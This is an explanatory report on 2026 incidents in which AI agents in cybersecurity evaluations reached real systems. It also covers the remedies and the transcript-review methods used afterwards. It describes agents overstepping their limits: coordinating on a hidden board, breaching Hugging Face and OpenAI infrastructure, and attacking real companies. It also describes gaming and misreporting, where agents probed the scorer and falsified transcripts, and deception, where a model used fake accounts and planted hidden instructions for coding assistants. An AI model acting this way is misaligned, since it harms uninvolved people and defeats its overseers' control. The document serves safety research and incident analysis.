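METR checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the run that produced each one. It concluded that its agents accounted for well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR believes it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

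The last figure in the table describes only agents that had already chosen to use a forbidden channel. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never found the board, so the figure does not mean that 90% of all the agents would attack another company if they had the chance.

Those that did were mostly stuck. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. The other 7% came from the remaining 700 tasks, which gives:

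(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as any other task. Part of this difference may be indirect, because an agent that cannot solve its task runs longer and so has more time to find the board.

### What the agents could do together

Within hours, the agents had worked out from public information how ExploitGym generates its flags. This discovery gave every agent on the board the answer to its own task, whereas an answer posted on the German wiki had helped with only one question.

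The agents did not use it, because they had read about the judge in the ExploitGym paper. They believed the judge would find where the flag first appeared in a transcript and fail any agent that had obtained it improperly. An agent that had seen its computed flag considered itself "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look. In this respect the board may have lowered the agents' scores, since an agent that had worked out the flag alone, without reading the paper, could have submitted it and passed.

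The board also preserved knowledge after a run ended. Because its founder was short of budget, it gave its notes to a second agent that arrived with the same task and far more budget. The second agent became the main coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents it recruited passed work on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR chose at random had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator.

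Some of the experiments were useful only to a group of agents. A run normally ends when the agent submits its answer, so an agent working alone can never observe the scorer. Several agents left behind a small program that would report to the board after they had submitted. The program could not help the agent that left it, and a fault in it might have spoiled that agent's submission. After many failures, one report contained the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

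Other agents tried to shut down the program they had to attack so that the system would replace it with an easier version the group had prepared. If the replacement did not arrive, the agent could not finish its task. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". In a related experiment, an agent tried to force a restart of its sandbox and never reported back, and the others told everyone not to repeat the experiment.

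Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they were already poisoned, because they had the least to lose. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. Running the experiment gives up 0.01 expected passes for that agent and adds 0.3 across the others. Several agents reasoned roughly like this, and one called its own sacrifice "rational".

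Training that rewards each run separately should discourage agents from giving up their own tasks to help others, because an agent that does so receives no reward. Their willingness to help may instead come from OpenAI training them to work together. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that this training might also explain why agents followed one another's instructions, but METR did not investigate this.

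The group was only partly organised. Agents named an owner for shared files, asked each other to hold back or veto a risky step, and began signing messages cryptographically after one posted under another's name by mistake. But one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and took silence as consent. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent working alone probably could not have reached some of these results. It is less sure that the cooperation helped overall, because some of it was a distraction and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

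### From the package store to Hugging Face

The agents brought in every kind of outside resource that the date task could have involved, except possibly human help. The times below are from OpenAI's timeline.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents obtained | Kind of resource |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | A page from a public bug tracker, their first success in reaching the internet since the rebuild | Information |
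| 8 July, 16:01 | The first confirmed message on a new board | Another run's work |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Control of a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud computing company | Computing power |
| 9 July, 18:14 | A leaked login for an online storage account | Credentials |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Fourteen working Hugging Face access tokens | Credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Settings and passwords from a Hugging Face server | Credentials |
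| 12 July, 17:28 | A private 731-megabyte file about a related benchmark, now inside an OpenAI sandbox | Information |

Each outside resource the agents brought in made the next one easier to get. The package store gave them an awkward route to the internet. On 9 July, an agent looking for solutions found a service on Modal belonging to CyberGym, which Axios' *Scoop* describes as the project behind ExploitGym. Modal's technology chief told Axios that the customer had left the service open, so anyone on the internet could run code on it. The agent found no useful solutions there, but it gained a machine outside OpenAI's network controls, which other agents used for research and later as a base for the attack.

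The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it hosted a restricted dataset of earlier CyberGym runs. On 10 July, an agent found the 14 tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Others applied for access to restricted datasets, and a few applications succeeded. If a dataset's owner approved one by hand, the owner unknowingly helped an agent. The agents rejected a proposal to email an owner directly.

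Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the tokens also found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. By the afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack. At 16:07, the agents began running their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

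According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets, so data left the test environment as well as entering it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders had altered public models or datasets. According to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Axios, the only customer material they reached was a collection of ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions in five datasets.

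The attack lost momentum at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once for a reason unrelated to security. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Many of the most important agents had probably not submitted an answer when they stopped, so their transcripts cannot show whether they would have submitted the computed flag.

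### Solutions or the scorer

OpenAI and METR disagree about what mainly motivated the agents. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. METR concludes that finding out how the scorer worked was a stronger motive. METR used AI models to label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their reasoning when they joined the attack, at the busiest time on the morning of 11 July. One agent could have several motives.

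| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. METR did not have time to check these motive labels carefully. The two categories also overlap, because an agent could want another run's transcript either for its solution or for clues about how the scorer had judged that run.

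Some of the disagreement may be about timing, because OpenAI's explanation fits the search that led to the attack, while METR's better fits the attack itself. On 8 and 9 July, agents were asking for benchmark material and searching other sites for solutions. By 11 July, most of them had the correct flag, and many were confident that no valid attack on their program existed, so they needed a way to convince the judge more than they needed a solution. OpenAI itself reports that this kind of reasoning kept agents working on the attack for days after they had the flag.

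Keeping every solution off the internet would have removed the agents' motive to search for solutions, which is an attempt at solution contamination. It would not have removed their motive to search for weaknesses in the scorer, which prepares for grader gaming. OpenAI could have removed that motive by telling the agents that it checked only the flag. They would then have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could have passed every task without exploiting anything.

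Commentators also disagreed about whether the agents had disobeyed. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue": "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word is fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. The instructions support Hobbhahn's view, because each agent was told to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

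Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one limited itself to actions that would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried. Some saw no way to do it because the test had no user present. In DeepMind's swarm, by comparison, about a quarter of the agents had raised the alarm.

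### How far the investigation could see

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only a small part themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

This choice was practical but awkward, because the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change a harmless description. It also made plain errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have caught any. The transcripts themselves were not fully reliable, because agents had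 falsified small parts of about 7% of them while testing ways to mislead the scorer.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI had closed off access to the research model, so METR could not run new experiments on it. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that every important omission was marked. METR acknowledges that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

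These limits affect the figures for motives more than the number of agents on the board. The number of agents comes from a simple text search and a check against random messages, so it is fairly reliable. The figures for motives depend on a model's reading of long and often cryptic reasoning, and they could be quite inaccurate.

### Why OpenAI noticed only on 19 July

OpenAI's security software raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access and more than eight days after they first obtained private data from a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion and had announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the unknown attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

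The delay happened mainly because nobody was watching what the agents wrote. OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, told Scientific American before the full reports came out that he was surprised OpenAI seemed to be adding monitors for whole sequences of actions only after the attack. He thinks such monitoring should be standard. Judging each step separately would work especially poorly in these tests, because a single attempt to exploit a program may be what the test requires.

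The agents were also harder to notice because much of their traffic went through the package store, which they had permission to use. The leaders of the early July response had missed the earlier board, so they had little reason to look for a new one. In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

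The alarm was raised over an attack on OpenAI itself. After 13 July, agents began targeting the company's internal network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. That day, agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator rights, although most of the original runs had ended days before.

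OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in the storage account that the agents had used, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

### What OpenAI closed at once

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours of the alarm and had blocked new ones by 20 July. That day, its staff disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also initially cut off all outbound traffic from the research sandboxes, and they required every sandbox to run in a small virtual machine. They later removed the package store from this environment.

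The models took longer to contain. OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version, which had little traffic. Unlike the repairs in early July, these steps withdrew the store, the test and the models, which stopped the immediate danger but left researchers with nothing to use.

### The plan and the failures it addresses

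OpenAI's longer-term plan, which has to let research continue, is to deny outbound traffic by default and permit only destinations on an allow-list. High-risk runs may use nothing beyond a service that supplies stored web pages. The table lists the main measures alongside the July failures.

| Failure | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The package store sent agents' requests to the internet | Outbound traffic only to approved destinations, with separate firewalls that a sandbox cannot change | An approved service may have a flaw of its own |
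| Agents took control of machines around their sandboxes | A virtual machine for high-risk code, and two independent layers of network isolation | Agents may find flaws in both layers |
| Agents found software flaws that OpenAI did not know about | Regular automated tests in which OpenAI's own models attack its research systems | The testing models may miss something |
| Nobody read the agents' reasoning during the tests | Monitoring of all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A model may not write down its plans |
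| Staff saw a warning in June and let the test continue | Responders must pause a run if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes | Frequent false alarms may wear responders down |
| Agents kept trying on impossible tasks | Graders that reward an agent for stopping or reporting the fault | Some agents may stop on tasks that are only hard |

Blocking outbound connections would have made the biggest difference to Hugging Face, because the agents could not have reached its site to attack it. They could still have shared flags through the board, which worked inside OpenAI's network.

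Removing the package store closed the known channel. OpenAI plans to isolate, restrict or replace other supporting services, mainly, it says, to keep them from becoming a route around the security boundary. A store of web pages shared by many runs could still reveal what each run had requested, as the package store did, unless OpenAI kept its contents fixed or gave each run a separate copy.

OpenAI also wants to train agents to distrust instructions from unverified sources. Such training might have weakened the coordinators, who relied on unfamiliar agents to accept assignments. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But the training would be less useful against the kind of sharing that happened on the German wiki, because an agent can copy an answer without trusting anyone's instructions.

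### Evidence that the remedies work

OpenAI later tested some of its measures on the July incident and found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert could have come two days after the agents reached the internet, but it would have left enough time to act. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if the alert had come only when Hugging Face's server first disclosed data, more than 11 hours would have remained before agents ran their first command there.

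This result is encouraging but is limited evidence of how the monitors would perform in a different incident. OpenAI had improved them using knowledge of what happened in July, an advantage they will not have against new behaviour. The rate of false alarms also matters. If monitors checked a million runs a day and wrongly raised a severe alert for one in 10,000, staff would have to investigate 100 false alarms daily, each within half an hour.

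In another test, OpenAI gave agents the harness and instructions from its public products. Their tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The same reduction would have cut the 700 agents in the attack to about seven. Seven might still have been enough, because one agent found both the tokens and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems, and another was the first to run commands there. But so few agents, without a crowd to encourage them, might never have made these discoveries.

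A test of the repaired environment would be better evidence than a replay of the July events, particularly if outsiders conducted it and measured whether one run could still pass information to another. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog's release notes for a new version of the package store software credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws, so other companies that use the software can fix them too.

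Cable and colleagues found that agents were still using a public scanning service to get around access limits in mid-September, three weeks after OpenAI published its plan. It is uncertain whether those agents ran in the environments that OpenAI had rebuilt. When OpenAI announced the plan, its largest planned training run was still on hold and some research was restarting slowly under the new controls, so the measures had not yet been tested on anything like the tens of thousands of persistent agents that had worked for days in July.

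## Security tests in which real systems could be reached

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a package store before they could reach the internet. In several other security tests in 2026, somebody had left the internet connection open, by mistake or on purpose. Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI then acted against companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests.

### A fictional target and a free choice of method

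Most of these tests were capture-the-flag challenges. The designer invents a company, builds a small network for it and hides a secret string, called a flag, on one of the machines. The agent has to break in and return the flag. The designer usually leaves the method open to see what the agent will try, whereas ExploitGym gives each agent a specific flaw to exploit.

This freedom means the agent has to work out what belongs to the exercise. Designers also add realistic details, so a convincing company website does not show that the company exists. If the agent can reach a real server and mistakes it for a target, it already has an instruction to attack.

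### Seven runs in Anthropic's records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, including one from a seventh such run, in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

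Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, built all the environments. Anthropic told the model each time that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The model did have internet access, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model noted in its reasoning that the website was real, but it went on to download users' email addresses, read their data and delete an account. Irregular had invented the user, so the real company's database could not have contained the name. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in three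 other runs. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials that it found inside the exercise. It had read instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Opening an account was difficult, and at one point the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but concluded that it was in a simulation.

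The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's database. The model mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

An internal research model lost its target machine when the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, tested whether what it saw was real, and decided it was seeing a sealed replica. It broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other competitors' targets. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

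In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Unable to stop, it kept looking for a way forward, broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's information. It assumed throughout that the machine was part of the exercise, and only 1% of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that it was not.

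In three of the four incidents, the agent had lost its target or failed to make progress before it went outside the test environment, much like the agents on OpenAI's message boards. The exception was Mythos 5, which chose its plan within the first 70 actions.

### Irregular's explanation and Meta's case

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how a fictional company in a security test came to share its name with a real one. The test examined whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a production database. Irregular's engineers checked the company name when they built the test but missed a little-known website that used it. Models received the name and the simulated target's internal addresses, and nearly all of them stayed inside the test environment. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and they usually began hundreds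 of turns into a run.

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but that scenario accounts only for the attacks by Opus 4.7. Anthropic's other incidents happened in different scenarios and were unrelated to the company's name. The incidents had the open connection in common.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a test. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), Meta did not name the model, but the news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had run the test with Irregular in a sandbox meant to be isolated. According to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*, a faulty configuration gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability in a real service. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades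 External Systems During Testing* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, adds that the model modified the system.

Irregular writes that the name it had chosen affected a few of its customers, and that all later disclosures concern the issue first reported on 30 July. Muse Spark 1.1 therefore probably had the fictional company's name and internal addresses, and treated the real website as its target. But Irregular names no customers and does not describe each model's reasoning, so it is unclear from its account whether Muse Spark 1.1 noticed that the target was real.

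Irregular also argues that the case shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken in. This is a good argument about the models' skill but is less convincing about their behaviour, because Anthropic's models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

### An open connection by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on for its July test. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

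In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others will install. It submitted the code to a public project on GitHub and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. It also wrote hidden instructions intended for people's AI coding assistants. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

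The agent was trying to bring in human help, and it could get the maintainer's approval only by deception. Another agent used GitHub to communicate across runs. It left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore not be independent, which makes the model's 21% rate less certain than an estimate from 43 independent runs would normally be.

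The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents. AISI noticed the behaviour when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe the challenge had no solution within its scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went outside the scope in some runs where they had what they needed. No one had told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

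### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a run becomes too long for a model to read at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added statements and clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

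After the researchers added about four facts about the target, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 facts added. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly made attacks much less frequent, which adding facts had not done.

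Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and behaviour clearly conflicted for only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated challenges to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

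| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
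| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might do worse in an easier environment. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but the possibility that they were in an alignment test also came up much more often in their runs. It came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

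There is some evidence that training helps. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the company's simulated challenges suggest that the newer models' low rates depend on the scenario. When the only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

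### Mistaken about the target, or unconcerned

A model that attacks a real system because it thinks the system is part of a game should stop once it learns that the system is real. If a model already knows this and continues, more information will not stop it, and it needs either a prohibition it will respect or a barrier that blocks its access.

Anthropic at first favoured the more innocent explanation, describing its incidents in July as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The company had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had good reason to doubt the first sign of a real website. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign it meets is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the probability that the internet is real from 1% to 9%, a second to 50% and a third to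 91%. These numbers are invented, and the signs are not independent, since a thorough simulation would reproduce many of them together. But over hundreds of actions, an agent that weighed the evidence fairly should have become much less certain that it was in a simulation.

Mythos 5 instead became more certain that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each tool result from the PyPI run separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted only 1% of them that way. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to say whether each result was real, while the original often did not address the question. The copies also had not seen the earlier signs of a simulation. Still, the original described 72% of the results as part of a simulation.

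Anthropic also changed details in the transcripts and let the models continue, to see which details affected their actions.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of a real system | More admissions that it might be real, but no clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, but in 22% of cases the model looked for a simulated registry |
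| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted on the real site in 67% of cases, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly reading without changing anything |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced with an invented one | Stopped in 0% of cases, compared with 5.5% before |
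| Research model | A statement that the target was real, placed in its own reasoning | Stopped in 100% of cases |

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but wrongly assumed, without checking, that its own actions were authorised. When Anthropic asked whether they were, the model answered yes 75% of the time, most often supposing that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic then asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that its actions were not allowed.

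The 5.5% figure suggests that the research model's decision to stop, which had looked like good news in July, was partly luck. However, each replay covered only ten actions, and a longer one would have given the model more chances to stop. The model did seem reluctant to attack real systems. When Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

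The results for Mythos 5 are harder to reconcile. In Anthropic's replay, it avoided the real registry after one unambiguous line, but in AISI's, it ignored 16 additions. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, while AISI's additions were in a summary that also described an attack in progress. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns had passed since the reminder.

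Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behaviour "motivated reasoning". They found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than the other models they tested, and that all of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. This is fairly strong evidence that the goal of finishing the task influenced the model's conclusions, but it does not show that the model knew the maintainer was real. Anthropic looked for signs of such knowledge in the model's internal activity and considers the results only weakly suggestive.

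In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgement and wrote that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still thinks they would not have happened in isolated environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses the attack on the GitHub maintainer. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

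Mythos 5 described real people as not real, so designers can't dismiss misconduct in a simulation just because the model described everything in it as not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such misconduct as important evidence of a failure.

### What an agent can learn from inside

UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to discover how and why they had deployed it. At first it could contact only the internal services that connected it to language models. It identified AISI, an employee's full name and the institute's cloud provider from technical details in its environment. It also reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand model names.

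The researchers closed gaps after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was in a test. Removing more detail may not prevent that conclusion, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

The researchers had asked OpenClaw to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can find but doesn't measure how often agents look without being asked. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real, while the research model did test this and reached the wrong answer. An agent may therefore know enough about its surroundings to behave better during a test and still misjudge whether it is about to harm somebody. It could also pass on what it has learned about its operators if it can contact an outside service.

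### Checks before and during a test

In Anthropic's incidents the connection was open by accident, so a designer could have found it by trying to contact an outside address before the test. The designer has to try this from every machine the agent might control, using every credential in the exercise. A check from the starting machine would have revealed Opus 4.7's direct connection, but Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the task, and the research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack. The designer should also repeat the check during long runs, since machines can shut down or change.

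Fictional targets need names and addresses that cannot belong to anyone else. Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before each run, but somebody could register one the next day. Internet standards reserve certain domain name endings, such as .test and .example, and some ranges of numerical addresses for use in documentation. Nobody can own these, so an agent that gets out cannot reach a real company through them. They also make it obvious that the target is fictional, which may change how the agent behaves. A designer who needs a realistic name can register it first and leave the site empty. Registering the missing Python package's name on PyPI beforehand would have blocked Mythos 5's plan there.

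The run should stop automatically on any unexpected outside contact. Irregular points out that ordinary security monitors are of little use in these tests, because they flag most of the attacks that the agent is supposed to make. An allow-list avoids this problem because it does not involve judging the agent's intentions. It is also unaffected by the model's reasoning, whereas one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the model had reasoned that the environment was simulated and the monitor accepted this.

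Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package at about action 1,400, so even a slow response to the first contact would have prevented the damage. But Opus 4.7 began downloading email addresses only about 25 actions after it found the real company. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so at an average pace those 25 actions would have taken between seven and 25 minutes. The 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a false alarm would have been too long.

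These checks need some adjustment when a test requires outside access. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but an allow-list could have permitted those downloads and blocked the rest of the internet. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access in its security tests, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. It is also checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Designers should also give agents a way to report a broken task, and should try it themselves before the run, because the early version of Opus 4.6 went on to attack a real system when it could not end its task.

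## Finding imported answers in transcripts

Checks before and during a test can miss a route to outside resources, and some tests have to leave part of the internet open. Testers usually look for imported answers by reading the transcripts afterwards. A large test produces far more transcripts than people can read, so testers increasingly have language models read them first.

### How CAISI reviewed its transcripts

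CAISI built a system of this kind to search transcripts that it had already collected from its own tests. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), it works as follows:

1. The system formats the transcript, including the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results.
2. It adds the original score and the intended solution, which is the reference fix for SWE-bench Verified, or a write-up and a working attack for Cybench.
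3. It adds a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything new.
4. Three different language models review this material. For each kind of cheating they suspect, they give a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. They also mark cases where cheating led directly to the solution.
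5. The system combines the three reviews, and CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. If three reviewers gave confidences of 9, 6 and 2, the average would be 5.7 and the case would count as a detection. Confidences of 9, 3 and 1 would average 4.3 and not count, even though one reviewer was almost certain. CAISI used disagreements like these to find unclear rules in its rubric.

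Reviewers need to know the intended solution because designers of hacking puzzles hide the flag in many different places. Opening an odd file may be cheating in one puzzle and the correct answer to another. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewers often flagged honest solutions until CAISI gave them the solution write-ups. They also had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had passed.

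CAISI first made its reviewers "overzealous", for example by asking them to flag every internet search, and then refined the rubric to remove false alarms. This order makes sense because people can dismiss a false flag but won't look at an imported answer that no reviewer flagged.

### The cases behind CAISI's figures

CAISI's lower bounds for successful contamination, 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, come from few cases. On Cybench, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 obtained flags or walkthroughs online in three runs and o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, it found that o3 read a newer version of the code in two runs. If CAISI tested only the five models it names, that is 2 of 2,490 runs, or 0.08%. For o3 alone, it is 2 of 498, or 0.4%. An average over several models can therefore hide a higher rate of cheating in one of them.

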